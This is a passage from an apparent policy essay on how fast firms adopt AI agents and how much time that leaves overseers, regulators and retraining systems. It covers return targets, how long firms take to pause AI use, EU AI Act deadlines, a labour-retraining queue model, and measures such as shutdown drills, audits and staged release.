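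A strict return target can also stop the project altogether, which leaves the overseer with one fewer agent to monitor. Firms under cost pressure may narrow their use of AI before they weaken their controls. ESG Dive, a trade news site, reports that many business leaders who had encouraged staff to use AI tools now want them to use the tools for fewer purposes.

Evidence on how firms handle review is mixed. In KPMG's polls, a growing share of large companies required a person to validate agents' output, while at the software company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers covered a falling share of code changes. A tight budget can't explain that fall, because the company put no limit on its AI spending. Its reviewers couldn't keep up with the volume. It is therefore plausible that return targets erode safeguards, especially where outsiders bear the losses, but the evidence for this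 is mostly arithmetic.

### How quickly can a firm stop an agent?

Extra time for oversight is of little use if firms can't act on a warning. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use if its cost exceeded approved limits.

That is slow for software that can do a week's work in an hour. Suppose the firm no longer reviews the invoice agent's work, and a model change makes the agent mishandle one query in ten. The agent handles about 80 queries a working day. If each error costs $500 and the firm takes five working days to stop the agent, it loses about $20,000, a quarter of what the unreviewed agent saves in a year.

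But the finding is poor evidence of how long an emergency stop takes, because the question was about money. A finance chief who discovers an overspend may need to find out which departments caused it, consult their managers and check contracts. An engineer who sees an agent deleting records might be able to revoke its password within minutes. Pausing AI across a large company is also a much bigger job than stopping one agent.

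Many companies seem to lack a quick, agreed procedure for deciding that AI use must stop, and finance chiefs' confidence in their controls may be a poor guide to whether one exists. Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly While Managing Risk* (2026) reports on a survey of 200 North American finance chiefs at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. It found that 96% were somewhat or very confident in their company's AI governance, though more than half were only somewhat confident.

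### Will the rules arrive in time?

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The first were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

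The first postponement in the EU's amendment lasts 16 months, while high hurdle rates and payback rules delayed the agent project in the threshold model by only three to seven months. Firms' strict return rules are therefore likely to give overseers less time than the amendment took away.

The table is based on the assumption that 5% of firms with each type of work use agents for it at the end of 2026, and on the ranges estimated for each type. The last row is for a hypothetical rule that the EU proposes at the end of 2026 and that takes as long as the first high-risk duties, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021.

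| Date | What happens | Firms using agents for routine office work | Firms using agents for regulated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | First high-risk duties apply | 7% to 10% | 6% to 8% |
| August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products apply | 8% to 16% | 6% to 10% |
| August 2033 | The imagined new rule applies | 26% to 86% | 14% to 46% |

On these assumptions, the existing duties take effect before most firms have an agent, even with the postponement. A rule that the EU has yet to propose could come too late for office work. The share of work affected would be higher than the share of firms using agents, and adoption is further along in programming than in either type of work in the table.

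The dates are also weak evidence of how good the rules will be. A regulator that writes a rule in 2027 will have seen few agents do regulated work without human approval, so it may have to guess which failures matter.

### Workers need time as well

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a different institution with limited capacity, the system that retrains workers who lose their jobs to automation. The model varies the speed of automation while keeping the eventual amount fixed.

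In the model, automation eventually replaces 35% of labour tasks, and a tenth of that has already happened at the start. Adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path. Annual job losses peak at 2.6% of the workforce on the slow path and 8.8% on the fast path.

The number who finish retraining each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

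Here U is the number of workers still retraining or looking for a new job, Z is the most workers the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which workers finish when there is no queue. Levy Yeyati uses US training records to set ρ at 1.26 a year. If Z is 2.6% of the workforce, the average wait grows quickly as the queue gets longer.

| Workers in the queue, as a share of the workforce | Average wait if the queue stays that long |
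|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.5 months |
| 1% | 12 months |
| 5% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 3.8 years |

As the wait grows, more workers give up and leave the labour force. They make up 8% of displaced workers on the slow path and 26% on the fast one, or about 2.5% and 8.2% of the whole workforce.

Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner, so it can be worthwhile. In the model, the faster path is better for welfare, which includes the value of time outside work, only if labour productivity rises by at least 7.2% by the end of the transition. For market output, the threshold is 12%. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with gains of 4.1% and 9.4% from two scenarios based on OECD estimates. Only the larger gain makes the faster path better for welfare, and neither makes it better for output.

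An employer has little reason to consider the queue. At the peak of the slow path, each additional displaced worker costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 years five years later. Waiting could therefore be better for society even when automating now is more profitable for the firm.

The numbers depend heavily on assumptions. If automation eventually replaces 25% of tasks instead of 35%, the welfare threshold falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. Levy Yeyati also had no measurement of retraining capacity and set it equal to the peak number of displaced workers on the slow path. That is about 4.5 million people a year in a workforce of 170 million, roughly the size of the US workforce. The federal programme that supplied the training records trained only about 37,000 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. The programme's figure greatly understates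 capacity, because many displaced workers find jobs without formal training, but 4.5 million could be far too high.

The slow path takes about ten years to get from 5% to 50%, and the fast path takes three. That gap of about seven years is as wide as the earlier four-to-eleven-year range for routine office work, which suggests that the speed of agent adoption could matter a good deal for workers.

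Inspectors could fall behind in the same way as retraining programmes. Suppose 100,000 firms will eventually adopt agents, and a regulator can inspect 6,000 a year. If adoption takes 11 years to go from 5% to 50%, no more than 6,000 firms adopt agents in any year, and the inspectors keep up. If it takes four years, the backlog grows to about 43,000 firms, which would take about seven years to inspect.

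### Ways to use a window, and to lengthen it

The least expensive measures help overseers make better use of whatever time they have. A firm could practise switching its agents off. For the invoice agent, a one-day drill would cost about $400 in clerks' time to answer the queries by hand, and it would show whether the firm still employs enough clerks to do so. Governments could also require firms to report serious incidents, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend. A report takes little time to write, but a firm may fear being sued over it, so prompt reports might need some protection.

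Outside audits cost more. In the invoice example, a hypothetical $15,000 a year for logs and an audit made the project unprofitable at a 15% discount rate. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring audits only for agents that can do serious harm to outsiders, and by letting customers of the same supplier share its test results. Making firms liable for the harm their agents do to others would give them a reason to pay for review, but it would also discourage some useful projects.

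Staged release gives overseers more time. If a developer released an agent to a few hundred firms a year before everyone else, overseers could study those cases first. A firm that had to wait would get the same invoice project a year later, which would reduce the project's value by about $4,100 at a 15% discount rate, much less than the cost of three years of audits. The delay would do far more harm if the agent protected a hospital from attack, so defensive tools should probably go to likely targets first.

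Governments can also influence the pace of adoption. *Too Fast to Adjust* (February 2026), the earlier version of Levy Yeyati's paper, lists regulation, liability, industry standards and the timing of public purchases as ways to do so. It argues that better retraining makes faster adoption safer, so a government that expands retraining has less need to slow firms down. In the November version, doubling retraining capacity from the start lowers the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%, while letting capacity grow by 5% a year lowers it only to 6.5%. This is a reason to expand retraining before layoffs begin, although some of the new places may go unused if the layoffs never happen.

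Outright restrictions on who may have a capability take more effort and resources than any other option. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Restrictions on an AI capability that runs on a gaming laptop would be harder to enforce because it requires nothing as scarce.
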